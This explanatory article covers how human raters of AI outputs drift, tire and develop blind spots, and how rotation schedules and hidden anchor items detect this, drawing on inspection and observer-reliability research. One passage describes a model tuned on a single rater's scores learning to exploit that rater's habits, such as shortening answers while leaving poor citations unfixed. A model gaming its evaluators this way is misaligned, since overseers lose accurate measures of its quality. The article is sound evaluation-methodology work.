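# Rotating human evaluators and using anchor examples to detect fatigue and drift

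## How human ratings shift over time, and why agreement does not show it

In human evaluation of AI, people read, watch or run a system's outputs and judge how good they are. The people who score or label these outputs are raters, though they may also be called annotators, evaluators, readers or reviewers. Raters' standards change over time. They tire within a session, their idea of a good answer shifts over weeks, and they look less closely at what they know well. Exam boards and inspection services have dealt with the same problem for much longer, and they use two remedies. Rotation is a schedule that moves raters between systems, tasks or partners. Anchor items are examples with a score fixed in advance, mixed unmarked into a rater's ordinary work.

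### What raters do in AI evaluation

People still do much of the scoring of AI output, even though automated scoring has spread widely. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, human evaluators compared each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Developers also use human labels to check automated judges, which are AI models that score other models' outputs. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six people labeled 90 responses, with two people labeling each response, and the automated judge gave the same label as the human in 86.7% of comparisons.

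The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to human ratings of four earlier models and then tried it on newer ones. The judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human raters had found 6.25%. The judge was at fault there, but a judge tuned to human labels will also reproduce any flaws in those labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that human labels may have many flaws, because researchers define the same criterion differently from study to study and often give raters vague instructions.

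### The ways a rating goes wrong

A *rubric* is the written criteria and scale that a rater uses. Two people using the same rubric can still give different scores.

*Severity* is the tendency to score lower than other raters on work of the same quality, and its opposite is leniency. A severe teacher might give a B to an essay that another teacher would give an A. Eckes (2017) reports in *Rater effects*, an editorial on the measurement of human ratings, that specialists generally consider severity the most pervasive and damaging rater error. *Central tendency* is the habit of scoring near the middle of the scale. If a diner gives every restaurant three stars out of five, the average may look reasonable, but the ratings don't help anyone choose where to eat. Eckes also lists halo, where a general impression affects scores on criteria that should be judged separately (neat handwriting raises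 the mark for argument), and bias, where a rater is harsher or more lenient with particular groups or tasks.

These errors can all be present on a rater's first day. Fatigue, drift and blind spots need time.

*Fatigue* is a loss of accuracy or consistency with time on task, which rest can restore. CIFAR-10H, a set of image labels, can show how accuracy changes during a session because it records in order the answers of 2,571 crowd workers, each of whom labeled 200 images. Average accuracy was 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) singles out one worker who improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose that worker for the shape of the curve, so the case doesn't show how common such sessions are.

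*Drift* is a lasting shift in a rater's standard that rest does not reverse. A cook who adds slightly more salt every month ends up finding the old recipe bland. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) found that some raters' accuracy on the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam changed significantly as scoring went on.

A *blind spot* is a kind of problem that a rater has stopped noticing or looking for. Blind spots are hard to find in a rater's average score because the scores on everything else may stay the same.

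Published work often does not distinguish fatigue from drift. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) uses "drift" for any change in severity over time, whether across several hours or several days. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* also uses the term for its finding that examiners in a practical medical exam scored the same video performances 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early. Tiredness could produce this small effect as easily as a changed standard. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the sentiment of texts in batches, and two of them gave steadily longer unbroken runs of the same label from batch to batch. The paper treats the long runs as a symptom of fatigue, but a change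 that builds across batches looks at least as much like drift, a lasting shift in how those people worked.

The timing of a change in ratings can help distinguish fatigue from a shift in the rater's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled items from research papers, in random order, as annoying or not. One of them labeled 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, where fatigue should have appeared, which suggests that the person's standard had changed between batches. This is only one person, though, and the researchers had analyzed the first batch before the second was labeled, so their findings may have primed the later labels.

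### Three meanings of "anchor"

The word *anchor* causes trouble because the literature uses it for three different things.

An anchor item is a hidden test of the rater. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes the usual practice in exam marking. The program mixes responses that experts have already scored into the pool of examinees' work, which is called seeding, then compares each rater's score with the experts' score, called the reference score.

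An exemplar is a scored example that trainers show raters to teach them what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Many exam programs call it an anchor paper. It cannot test whether a rater still applies the scoring standard, because the rater has already seen the score.

Anchoring bias, which is unrelated to either, is the tendency for the first number a person sees to pull their later estimates toward it. For example, a high asking price raises what buyers offer for a house. Raters are exposed to this bias when they see a colleague's score before giving their own.

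### What agreement statistics measure

Teams usually check the quality of their raters by measuring whether they agree. The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. However, raters can agree often by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 outputs at random and flag the other 10. They will still agree on about 82 outputs, mostly because both pass nearly everything.

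Cohen's kappa takes the luck out. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, gives the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If the two raters above agree on 92 outputs, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of labels, with a kappa of 0.76, and the kappa between the automated judge and the people was 0.71. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between automated judges and human experts across ten studies.

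Kappa can also mislead when one label covers almost everything, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Three experts who checked labels for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, more often than the raters in *EUDAIMONIA*, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". It makes sense to report both raw agreement and kappa.

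No agreement formula can show whether raters are accurate if the only data are their scores for the same outputs. Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares raters with one another, from an external one, which compares them with scores that experts have set. Percent agreement and kappa between raters are internal, so they can be high even when raters agree on the wrong score.

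### When all the raters shift together

Suppose three raters score samples from one AI system on a five-point scale, and nobody changes the system between January and April.

| | January average | April average |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Rater B | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Rater C | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| All three | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Gap between A and C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The system seems to have improved by 0.4 points. A is still the most severe rater and C the most lenient, and the gaps between the raters are the same as in January. Percent agreement need not change either. If all three now give one extra point to the same 40% of outputs, the difference between any two raters on any output stays the same, and so does the share of outputs on which they match. Kappa may change slightly, because its chance term depends on how often raters use each score, but the team could not tell from that change that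 the standard had moved.

In measurement theory, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, random errors make a measurement unreliable, while systematic errors, which lean in one direction, make it invalid. Agreement between raters is mainly a check on random error, so it can miss a shift that every rater shares, because that error is systematic.

The best evidence that shared shifts happen in AI evaluation comes from Chatbot Arena, where the standard moved the other way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose one answer, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. But in 2024,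 when voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the shift.

Changes in who votes do not explain the rise. Within the same voter, as far as a network address can identify one, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and voters who joined later were stricter from the start. Harder questions do not seem to explain it either, since the share also rose on easy English prompts, but the data contain no prompt text, so some doubt remains. This rise in strictness hid the models' progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6% of the time, compared with 19.4%).

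Chen and colleagues then tried to correct for the shift in eighteen frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that estimate. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The unchanged models served as rough anchor items, since the prompts still varied. These raters were members of the public who chose to vote, and the ratings of paid raters with a rubric may shift less.

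Agreement does become informative when one set of scores is fixed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI models score student essays that already had human scores. Judges with similar correlations with the human scores (.47 to .56) differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, so the correlations reflected almost none of the difference in severity. But Sunkavalli had also predicted that a new version of a judge could change in severity without any change in its agreement with the human scores, and that prediction failed because agreement changed in four of five version changes. The human scores in this study were fixed, whereas three raters who drift in step have no fixed score to be compared with.

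Exam programs get a fixed point of comparison by having raters rescore old responses. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) treat kappa as suitable for measuring whether the old and new scores agree, but use a test of direction to find whether the new scores are higher or lower. Statistical adjustment does not replace this rescoring. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a Rasch model to place AI judges on a scale set by human raters. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity alongside the quality of the work, but Uto points out that the usual version assumes severity does not change.

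### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

A team may detect a shift in ratings without knowing its cause. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters had come to expect more from answers or had become better at spotting flaws. Distinguishing the two requires outputs with known flaws.

With such outputs a team can count two things. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that a rater flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater flags anyway. Neither is enough alone, since a rater who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions made on uncertain evidence, combines them:

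d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′ (read "d-prime"), is how well a rater separates good outputs from bad ones. The rater's threshold, c, is how much evidence the rater needs before flagging a problem, so a higher c means fewer flags. Percent agreement mixes the two, while measuring them separately helps a team work out why a score changed.

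### What rotation and anchor items can each do

Rotation evens out the effect of differences between raters. Suppose Rater A from the table scores one system all month and Rater C scores another that is just as good. The second system will look 0.4 points better. If A, B and C each score an equal share of both systems, both will average 3.2, and nobody has to work out which rater is severe. Rotation also brings in raters who have not yet learned to overlook a system's usual faults.

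Rotation does not help with a shift that all the raters share. By April, the same rotation would give both systems a score of 3.6, and both would seem to have improved. New raters also do not necessarily restore the old standard, as the newcomers on Chatbot Arena showed.

Anchor items detect that shared shift. If the panel averaged 3.2 on a set of anchor items in January and 3.6 on the same items in April, its standard has moved, and a 0.4-point rise in the system's scores over that period is not evidence of improvement. If the anchor scores have held steady while the system's scores have risen, the team has much better reason to believe the system improved. But experts can only build an anchor item around a flaw they have already found, so the set will not include flaws that everyone has overlooked. Finding those still depends on someone new to the system.

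## Why a reviewer who stays with one system finds fewer problems

Most of the evidence that newcomers notice more comes from professional inspections. Inspection services record who visited a site, when, and how many faults they wrote down, so researchers can compare a first visit with a later one by the same person. Inspectors usually record fewer faults on return visits. The reason is much harder to establish, because the inspector may be looking less carefully, the people at the site may have learned what that inspector cares about, or the site may be in better shape.

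### First visits and return visits

Florida's Division of Hotels and Restaurants sends inspectors unannounced to check restaurants against a list of 55 items, from food temperature to fire extinguishers. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 of these inspections, which 358 inspectors carried out at 60,976 restaurants between 2004 and 2010. In about a quarter, the inspector had never been to that restaurant before. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. They reported 37% more critical violations, a category that includes rodents and bad wiring.

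The number of reported violations jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops on that inspector's second visit, and then barely changes. When the new inspector replaces someone who had visited four times, Jin and Lee's regression predicts 0.29 fewer critical violations on the new inspector's second visit than on the first, but only 0.013 fewer on the third than on the second. The first drop is large, about 18% of the average of 1.62 critical violations per inspection.

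The gap between newcomers and returning inspectors was also larger where the previous inspector had made more visits. Newcomers reported 32% more critical violations than returning inspectors when the previous inspector had made one to three visits, and 49% more after four to six.

### Dirty kitchens and bribes

The gap could be an accident of scheduling. If the division sent its newcomers to the dirtiest kitchens, they would find more there without looking any harder. Jin and Lee checked whether a bad inspection made a new inspector more likely next time. It made one slightly less likely, by 0.14 percentage points for each extra violation. (Critical violations on their own pushed the other way, and the two economists had no good explanation for that.)

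Staff turnover also provided a natural experiment. When inspectors in a district retire or start work, some restaurants get a new inspector for reasons unrelated to their kitchens. With this method, the newcomer effect for critical violations was 0.27, the same as in the main regression. For non-critical violations it nearly tripled, from 0.39 to 1.14, so the check supports the direction of that effect better than its size.

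Jin and Lee reject regulatory capture, where inspectors come to serve the people they inspect, as an explanation, mainly because there is so little to gain. Only 1.6% of regular inspections lead to a fine, the average fine is $861, a separate branch sets the amount, and the restaurant can appeal. An owner willing to pay a bribe would also have a reason to pay it on the first visit. These arguments only address money, so they don't rule out an inspector who has grown fond of the owner and overlooks small violations.

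### Attention or catering

That leaves two explanations that are harder to separate. One is catering. Suppose an inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature. A restaurant that expects this inspector back will scrub the bathrooms and neglect the refrigerator, so a new inspector who cares about temperature will find plenty wrong. The other is falling attention. On a first visit, the inspector doesn't know where the problems are and has to look everywhere. On the next visit, the inspector is tempted to go straight to the places that had problems last time.

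Catering depends on who the previous inspector was. Falling attention does not, since it should appear even if every inspector had identical standards. Jin and Lee used this difference to estimate the two effects in one model, which in simplified form is:

log(expected violations) = β₁ · New + μ(current) + β₂ · [μ(current) − μ(previous)] + other terms

Here μ is an inspector's usual strictness in a category of violation, which the model estimates from that person's whole record across all restaurants. New is 1 on a first visit and 0 otherwise. β₂ measures catering. If the kitchen had prepared for a lenient inspector and a strict one came instead, the strict one should find more violations than strictness alone would predict. β₁ measures the effect of a first visit regardless of who came before, which Jin and Lee interpret as attention. The other terms include the restaurant, the month and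 the length of the previous inspector's relationship with the restaurant.

On a first visit, a new inspector reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors (such as food temperature and hand washing) and 12.7% more non-critical violations than a predecessor returning for a second visit. The paper's headline range of 13–18% comes from these figures and accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the raw gap.

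Catering to the last inspector's standards had a small effect. A new inspector who was 65% stricter than the last one found only 1.9% more critical violations than strictness alone would predict. The effect did not appear for risk factors, and for non-critical violations the estimate was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

A restaurant could still cater within a category by attending to one item and ignoring another. To test this, Jin and Lee reran the model on four frequently cited items. Newcomers reported more violations on all four. The effect ranged from 9.0% to 16.7% for three of the items but was 3.8% for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food, compared with 12.7% for the non-critical category as a whole. Jin and Lee conclude that catering within categories explains only a small part of the attention effect, which seems fair for the first three items but less so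 for food-contact surfaces.

Nobody observed these inspectors at work, so their attention is inferred from what remains after the model accounts for strictness. Jin and Lee also leave open why attention would fall. Inspectors may skip a corner that was clean last time to make sensible use of a limited visit, or they may be reluctant to contradict their own earlier reports, which would be confirmation bias.

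### Rotation against training

Training all inspectors to the same standard could fix the problem if it came only from differences in their standards. Training would not help if inspectors also pay less attention after their first visit, because well-trained inspectors would do the same. Florida already required at least 120 hours of training in an inspector's first year, yet inspectors returning to a site still found fewer problems than those seeing it for the first time.

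Jin and Lee used their model to simulate both remedies. In one simulation, they assigned inspectors to restaurants at random within each district, which raised the share of first visits from 27% to over 80%. Detected violations rose by 11.3% (non-critical) to 17.6% (critical), mostly because inspectors pay more attention on first visits. In another, they kept the real assignments but made every inspector equally strict. Detected violations fell slightly when all inspectors were set to the average strictness, but detected critical violations rose from 1.6 to 5.0 per inspection when all were as strict as the strictest inspector.

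| Critical violations per inspection | Average |
|---|---|
| Actual assignments | 1.62 |
| Random assignment | 1.90 |
| Every inspector of average strictness | 1.49 |
| Every inspector as strict as the strictest | 5.02 |

The gain from universal strictness was 12 to 17 times the gain from rotation, depending on the category. Jin and Lee therefore suggest that rotation is more cost-effective only if the training would cost more than 12 to 17 times as much. But this comparison assumes that training could make every inspector as strict as the strictest in the state, and that more reported violations are always better. Jin and Lee could not count false alarms, because the records list only the violations inspectors reported, without confirming that they were real. For a team that scores AI outputs, tripling the number of flags would not obviously be an improvement.

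### Whether returning inspectors miss real faults

A fall in reported violations may also mean that the kitchen has improved. George Ball, who studies the regulation of medical devices, made this point about earlier research on inspectors. Quoted by Today's Medical Developments, he argued that product recalls are a more objective outcome "because that's hard to manipulate". If inspectors report less because a plant is better run, its products should fail less often afterwards, whereas failures should hold steady or rise if the inspectors are missing problems.

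In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) followed medical-device plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over seven years, with data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. They estimated the hazard of a recall, which is the rate at which recalls occur among plants at a given moment. Compared with the hazard after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the hazard was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. If ten plants in a hundred would have had a recall over some short period after a first visit, about twelve would after a second.

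A good inspection result reliably predicted fewer recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but it became a weaker predictor as the same person kept returning.

The rise after third visits rests on fairly few cases. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. It also shows that investigators who knew a plant were about as likely as newcomers to give it the most severe outcome, official action, which complicates the idea that inspectors become more lenient. If they gave bad results as often as before but their results predicted recalls less well, they may have lost sensitivity without raising their threshold. That reading is tentative, because official action is only one of three possible outcomes.

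The FDA didn't assign its investigators at random. It may send people back to plants it already worries about, and the recalls could then be due to the plant rather than the investigator's familiarity with it. In the appendix's check, neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted whether it would get an investigator who knew it. Investigators tended to have more experience at plants whose devices need the most demanding kind of FDA approval. The main analysis adjusts for the type of approval, but it can't adjust for things the FDA knew about a plant and never recorded.

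The cause is also unsettled. Enno Siemsen, who co-wrote the study, suggested that a plant may relax its standards as it becomes familiar with the investigator. If so, much of the change would be in the plant rather than in what the investigator notices. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The FDA did not test the policy, so these figures are a projection from past records.

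### Familiarity with a site and skill at the job

The inspection studies suggest that general experience and familiarity with one site have different effects. They partly support the objection that rotation loses the benefits of knowing a place, since inspectors who know it should know where to look and need less time to find their way around. Critics of mandatory auditor rotation in finance make the same argument, that a new auditor has to relearn the client's business.

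In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited that factory before, and also when the team had less auditing experience or less training. Managers at the auditing firm described skills such as working out that a factory uses child labor on a day when no children are there. Experienced auditors take such skills to the next factory, so rotating them between sites need not mean losing those skills.

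Florida's inspectors seem to contradict this. In their first 30 recorded inspections they reported 18–27% more violations than they did later, after allowing for how strict each person was. Jin and Lee suggest that these inspectors still remembered their training well and had not yet learned where to pay less attention. Short and colleagues discuss another possibility from earlier research on regulators, which is that new inspectors cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations matter. Experienced inspectors may see the same fault and decide that it is trivial. If so, the novices' extra violations would include many trivial ones, and the count alone can't show which explanation is right.

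Using FDA data, Ball and colleagues separated investigators who had made the previous inspection of the same plant from those who came back after somebody else had inspected it. Back-to-back experience was associated with a higher recall hazard, while experience with a gap was associated with a hazard about 40% lower for each unit of such experience in the model. Investigators who return after a colleague may keep their knowledge of the plant but regain some alertness, or managers may not settle into a relationship with them. The evidence is tentative because there were only 423 such visits and the researchers looked at this after their main analysis. Still, it suggests that a team might not have to choose between a fresh reviewer and one who knows the system. Ball and colleagues proposed sequencing, where nobody inspects the same plant twice in a row, as an alternative to never sending the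 same person back.

### Raters who drift together

Evaluators who rate together can also get used to each other. They discuss hard cases, settle on informal rules, and build a shared standard that nobody outside the group knows. They still agree closely with each other, but their scores drift away from everyone else's.

Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1970s, when much research on children's behavior relied on students who watched a classroom and recorded what each child did. In a laboratory experiment, *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, pairs of raters coded behavior for which the researchers had a fixed set of correct codings. Pairs who were told how well they agreed with each other and with the correct codings improved on both measures. Pairs who were told only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more but matched the correct codings less. Pairs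 who received no feedback got worse on both measures. A manager who rewards only agreement may therefore be training raters to converge on the wrong answer.

In *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, a master's thesis from the 1970s, Wildman looked at how such groups begin. Sixteen students learned to code nine kinds of disruptive behavior from videotapes of nursery-school children. A graduate student trained four pairs to a common standard, and the other four pairs worked out the rules for themselves. Afterwards, agreement was 70% within pairs and 62% between pairs, even between pairs with the same kind of training. Average agreement was almost the same under both methods, at 66%, so it didn't reveal that the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior than the self-taught students.

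In a larger experiment, Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977) had three groups of four raters code classroom videotapes for 22 days. Raters agreed considerably more with members of their own group than with members of other groups. Agreement also rose if raters knew who was checking them and when, or if no one was in the room to stop them from cheating.

O'Leary and Kent, in a 1973 review that Wildman quotes, reported that the differences between groups were too unstable for a statistician to measure once and subtract. The differences were also large enough to create a false treatment effect if one group watched the treated children and another watched the rest. An AI team would have the same problem if one panel scored the old version of a model and another scored the new one.

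Raters also adjust to whoever is checking them. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), using two assessors who each had their own version of the coding rules. When raters knew which assessor would check their work, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other, so they had evidently shifted their criteria toward that assessor's. When they didn't know they were being checked, their agreement with both assessors fell substantially, and they recorded less disruptive behavior than either assessor did.

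Some of what these researchers called drift was a sudden drop in accuracy rather than a gradual change in standards. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence on Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students until they matched the correct codings at least 70% of the time, then told them that real data collection had begun. Accuracy dropped by an average of 16%, mostly at once, and then stayed fairly level. One group knew which days it would be spot-checked, and its accuracy rose on those days and fell again afterwards. Students who believed that a random fifth of their work might be checked did no better overall than students who expected no checks. Difficulty may explain part of the drop, because agreement was lower on clips with more complicated behavior. Raters who qualify on easy examples may never have been as accurate as their test results suggested.

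A 1977 review, *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*, covered the concerns that Kazdin and others had about agreement between raters. Researchers still guard against these problems. *Examining a Positive Variation of the Good Behavior Game*, a study of preschool children, used a randomized schedule to decide which child each rater watched every day, in order to reduce drift and keep raters from favoring particular children. The study did not compare rotation with keeping raters on the same children.

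Reviewers do not always drift. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* describes a coding project that ran for nine months with minimal variation in the results. Coding what happens to a ball may leave less room for personal interpretation than deciding whether a child is being disruptive. Many judgments about AI outputs, such as whether an answer is helpful or condescending, look more like the judgment about the child.

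### From kitchens to AI systems

None of these inspectors, auditors or students scored AI outputs, so the size of any effect on AI raters is a guess. The closest evidence from AI points in the other direction, since voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter over time, while Florida's inspectors reported fewer problems when they came back. But those voters saw unnamed models in changing pairs and had little chance to get used to any one system. We can't infer much from their behavior about someone who spends three months reviewing the same assistant.

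Falling attention seems most likely to matter when raters choose what to examine. Someone reviewing a long record of a coding agent's work can't check every line. If the agent invented function names in the first week, the rater may keep checking function names and stop looking at how the agent handles passwords. A rater who compares two short answers has less to skip. If people who rate AI systems behaved like Florida's inspectors, most of the loss of attention would come after their first encounter with a system, so replacing raters once a year would recover little of it.

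Catering to a reviewer could be a bigger problem for AI than it was for restaurants. A Florida restaurant usually saw an inspector less than twice a year and had to guess at that person's tastes. An AI development team may receive thousands of scores from the same rater and can tune a model on them. Suppose this rater dislikes long answers and rarely checks citations. The model's answers will get shorter and its scores will rise, but its citations will stay as bad as they were. This can happen without anyone on the team intending it or knowing the rater's habits. Payment may add to the problem. Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for its own audit, and AI developers often pay the people who rate their models.

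Shared drift applies most directly to AI evaluation, because the 1970s raters did nearly the same job of applying written categories to recorded behavior. An AI evaluation team that settles its disagreements in a group chat develops the same kind of private rules. A new member who learns those rules from colleagues will soon agree with them, so comparing the panel with raters who have never talked to it is a better test for drift than comparing it with a new member.

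An AI team can also run the experiment that Florida's regulators could not, because saved outputs don't change between reviews the way a kitchen changes between visits. The team can give the same batch, with known flaws in some of the outputs, to several raters who have worked on the system for months and several equally skilled raters who have never seen it. Raters should preferably be assigned to the two groups at random, and one rater in each would be too few to separate the effect of familiarity from personal differences. If the newcomers have higher sensitivity, familiarity has probably made the other raters worse at detecting flaws. If the groups differ only in their thresholds, the newcomers are no better at detecting flaws.

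## Drawing up a rotation schedule that keeps scores comparable

A rotation schedule evens out differences in how harshly raters score only if it spreads each rater's work across all the systems. The team has to choose what rotates and how often, how many raters change at once, how much of their work overlaps, and how new raters join.

### Two raters and two systems

Suppose System A deserves an average of 3.6 on a five-point scale and System B deserves 3.4. A strict rater scores everything 0.3 too low, and a lenient rater scores everything 0.3 too high. If the strict rater takes A and the lenient rater takes B, A gets 3.3 and B gets 3.7, so the worse system scores higher. If the raters swap systems halfway through the month, their errors cancel and both averages are right.

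| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Fixed assignment | 3.3 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| Swap halfway | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Swap halfway, both raters drift up by 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Swap halfway, only the lenient rater drifts up by 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

In the fourth row, both raters become 0.4 more generous in the second half of the month. Half of each system's scores come from that period, so both averages end up 0.2 too high, while the gap between the systems stays correct. Rotation protects only that comparison, so anchor items are needed to keep the averages themselves accurate.

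Drift also distorts comparisons when raters drift separately. In the last row, only the lenient rater drifts, and that rater is scoring A, so the drift raises only A's average and the gap doubles. The raters could have avoided this by each scoring some of A and some of B every day. Both averages would then have been 0.1 too high, and the gap would have been correct.

### What to rotate

The best-tested option is to have every rater score every system on the same inputs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied translations from 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three professional translators had scored each translation, and the researchers drew subsets of these scores to simulate many smaller studies. They checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same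 direction in a second study with the same design. For German, rankings were about twice as stable when one rater scored every system's translation of a document as when translations were assigned to raters without regard to system.

Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a great deal, though generally less. It cancels out a rater's overall severity, but not a more specific bias such as a dislike of informal wording in news stories. Both cancel out when the rater scores every system's output for the same document.

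The drawback is that every rater soon knows every system, so nobody can look at one with fresh eyes. A team could keep one or two raters away from each system for a while and then have them look for problems the other raters miss, as long as it keeps their scores out of the main comparison.

Raters should also rotate across task types, because a rater may be strict about code and relaxed about essays. But rotating raters cannot fix a plan that gives different systems different tasks. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for a program that estimates rater severity, gives an example where four people did only Task X, four others did only Task Y, and the Task X group got lower ratings. Nobody can tell from the ratings whether that group was less able or Task X was harder. An AI team has the same problem if it tests one system on coding and another on writing.

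If a system is always scored last in the day, its scores will include any effect of the evaluators' tiredness. Shuffling the outputs within each session prevents this with almost no extra work. It also guards against order effects unrelated to fatigue. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a rating may depend on what the rater has just scored, which common statistical models ignore.

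When two people score the same output, they should also change partners. This keeps a pair from developing its own scoring rules and lets the team compare how severely everyone on the panel scores. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, a study of practical medical exams, recommends at least two raters per examinee and several changes of partner during the exam. Somebody has to check that the changes happen. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that raters may not follow the plan unless somebody supervises them carefully, and at worst may never change partners.

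Riley and colleagues also recommend giving each rater an equal share of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made the German rankings more stable, while the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the scoring. The researchers attribute this to noise, since the Chinese raters agreed well on the overall ranking but poorly on single documents. The raters were experts, and the study measured only whether rankings repeat, not whether score levels do.

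### How often to rotate

Short blocks are better than long ones for comparing systems, because a change in how one rater scores then affects all the systems. Slow rotation would also do little to keep raters alert if AI raters resemble Florida's restaurant inspectors, who reported fewer problems from their second visit to a restaurant onward. But someone who reviews long records of a coding agent's work needs time to learn how that agent operates, and switching every hour would waste much of that learning.

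A team that needs longer blocks can use a Latin square, a grid in which each system appears once in every row and once in every column. Here four raters score four systems over four weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Rater 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Rater 4 | D | A | C | B |

Suppose the four raters' scores are off by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Each rater scores every system once, so these errors cancel in each system's average. If the whole panel also becomes 0.1 more generous each week, every system's average rises by the same 0.15. In this square, each system also comes directly after every other system exactly once. If an excellent system makes the next one look worse, that affects each of the other systems once.

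The balance holds only once the square is complete. After two weeks, Raters 1 and 2 have scored System B, which makes it look 0.2 too low, and Raters 3 and 4 have scored System D, which makes it look 0.2 too high. A manager who checks the results then will see a 0.4 gap between the two systems even if they are equally good. A rater who quits in week 3 leaves a similar imbalance. The balance also requires that no rater drifts alone and that no rater is especially hard on one system.

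No two raters in this square score the same output. The team can still compare how severely the raters score if each system stays the same for all four weeks and its outputs are assigned at random. If a developer updates a system halfway through, the comparison is no longer reliable. It is safer to add a small batch of outputs each week that all four raters score.

### Replacing a few raters at a time

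Suppose a system deserves a score of 3.5 throughout the spring. In March, four raters who each score 0.2 too low give it an average of 3.3. In April, the team replaces all four with raters who each score 0.2 too high, and the average rises to 3.7. The change of raters now looks like a large improvement in the system. If the developer also released a new version on April 1, the team can't tell how much of the rise came from the new version.

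If the team instead replaces one rater a month, the average is 3.4 in April and still reaches 3.7 by July, so staggering alone doesn't keep the raw average steady. But three of the March raters remain on the panel in April, and their average is still 3.3, so the system has probably not changed. The newcomer averages 3.7 on comparable outputs and is therefore 0.4 more lenient, a difference the team can subtract from the newcomer's scores. The team can do the same in May and June, because each month's panel shares three raters with the previous month's.

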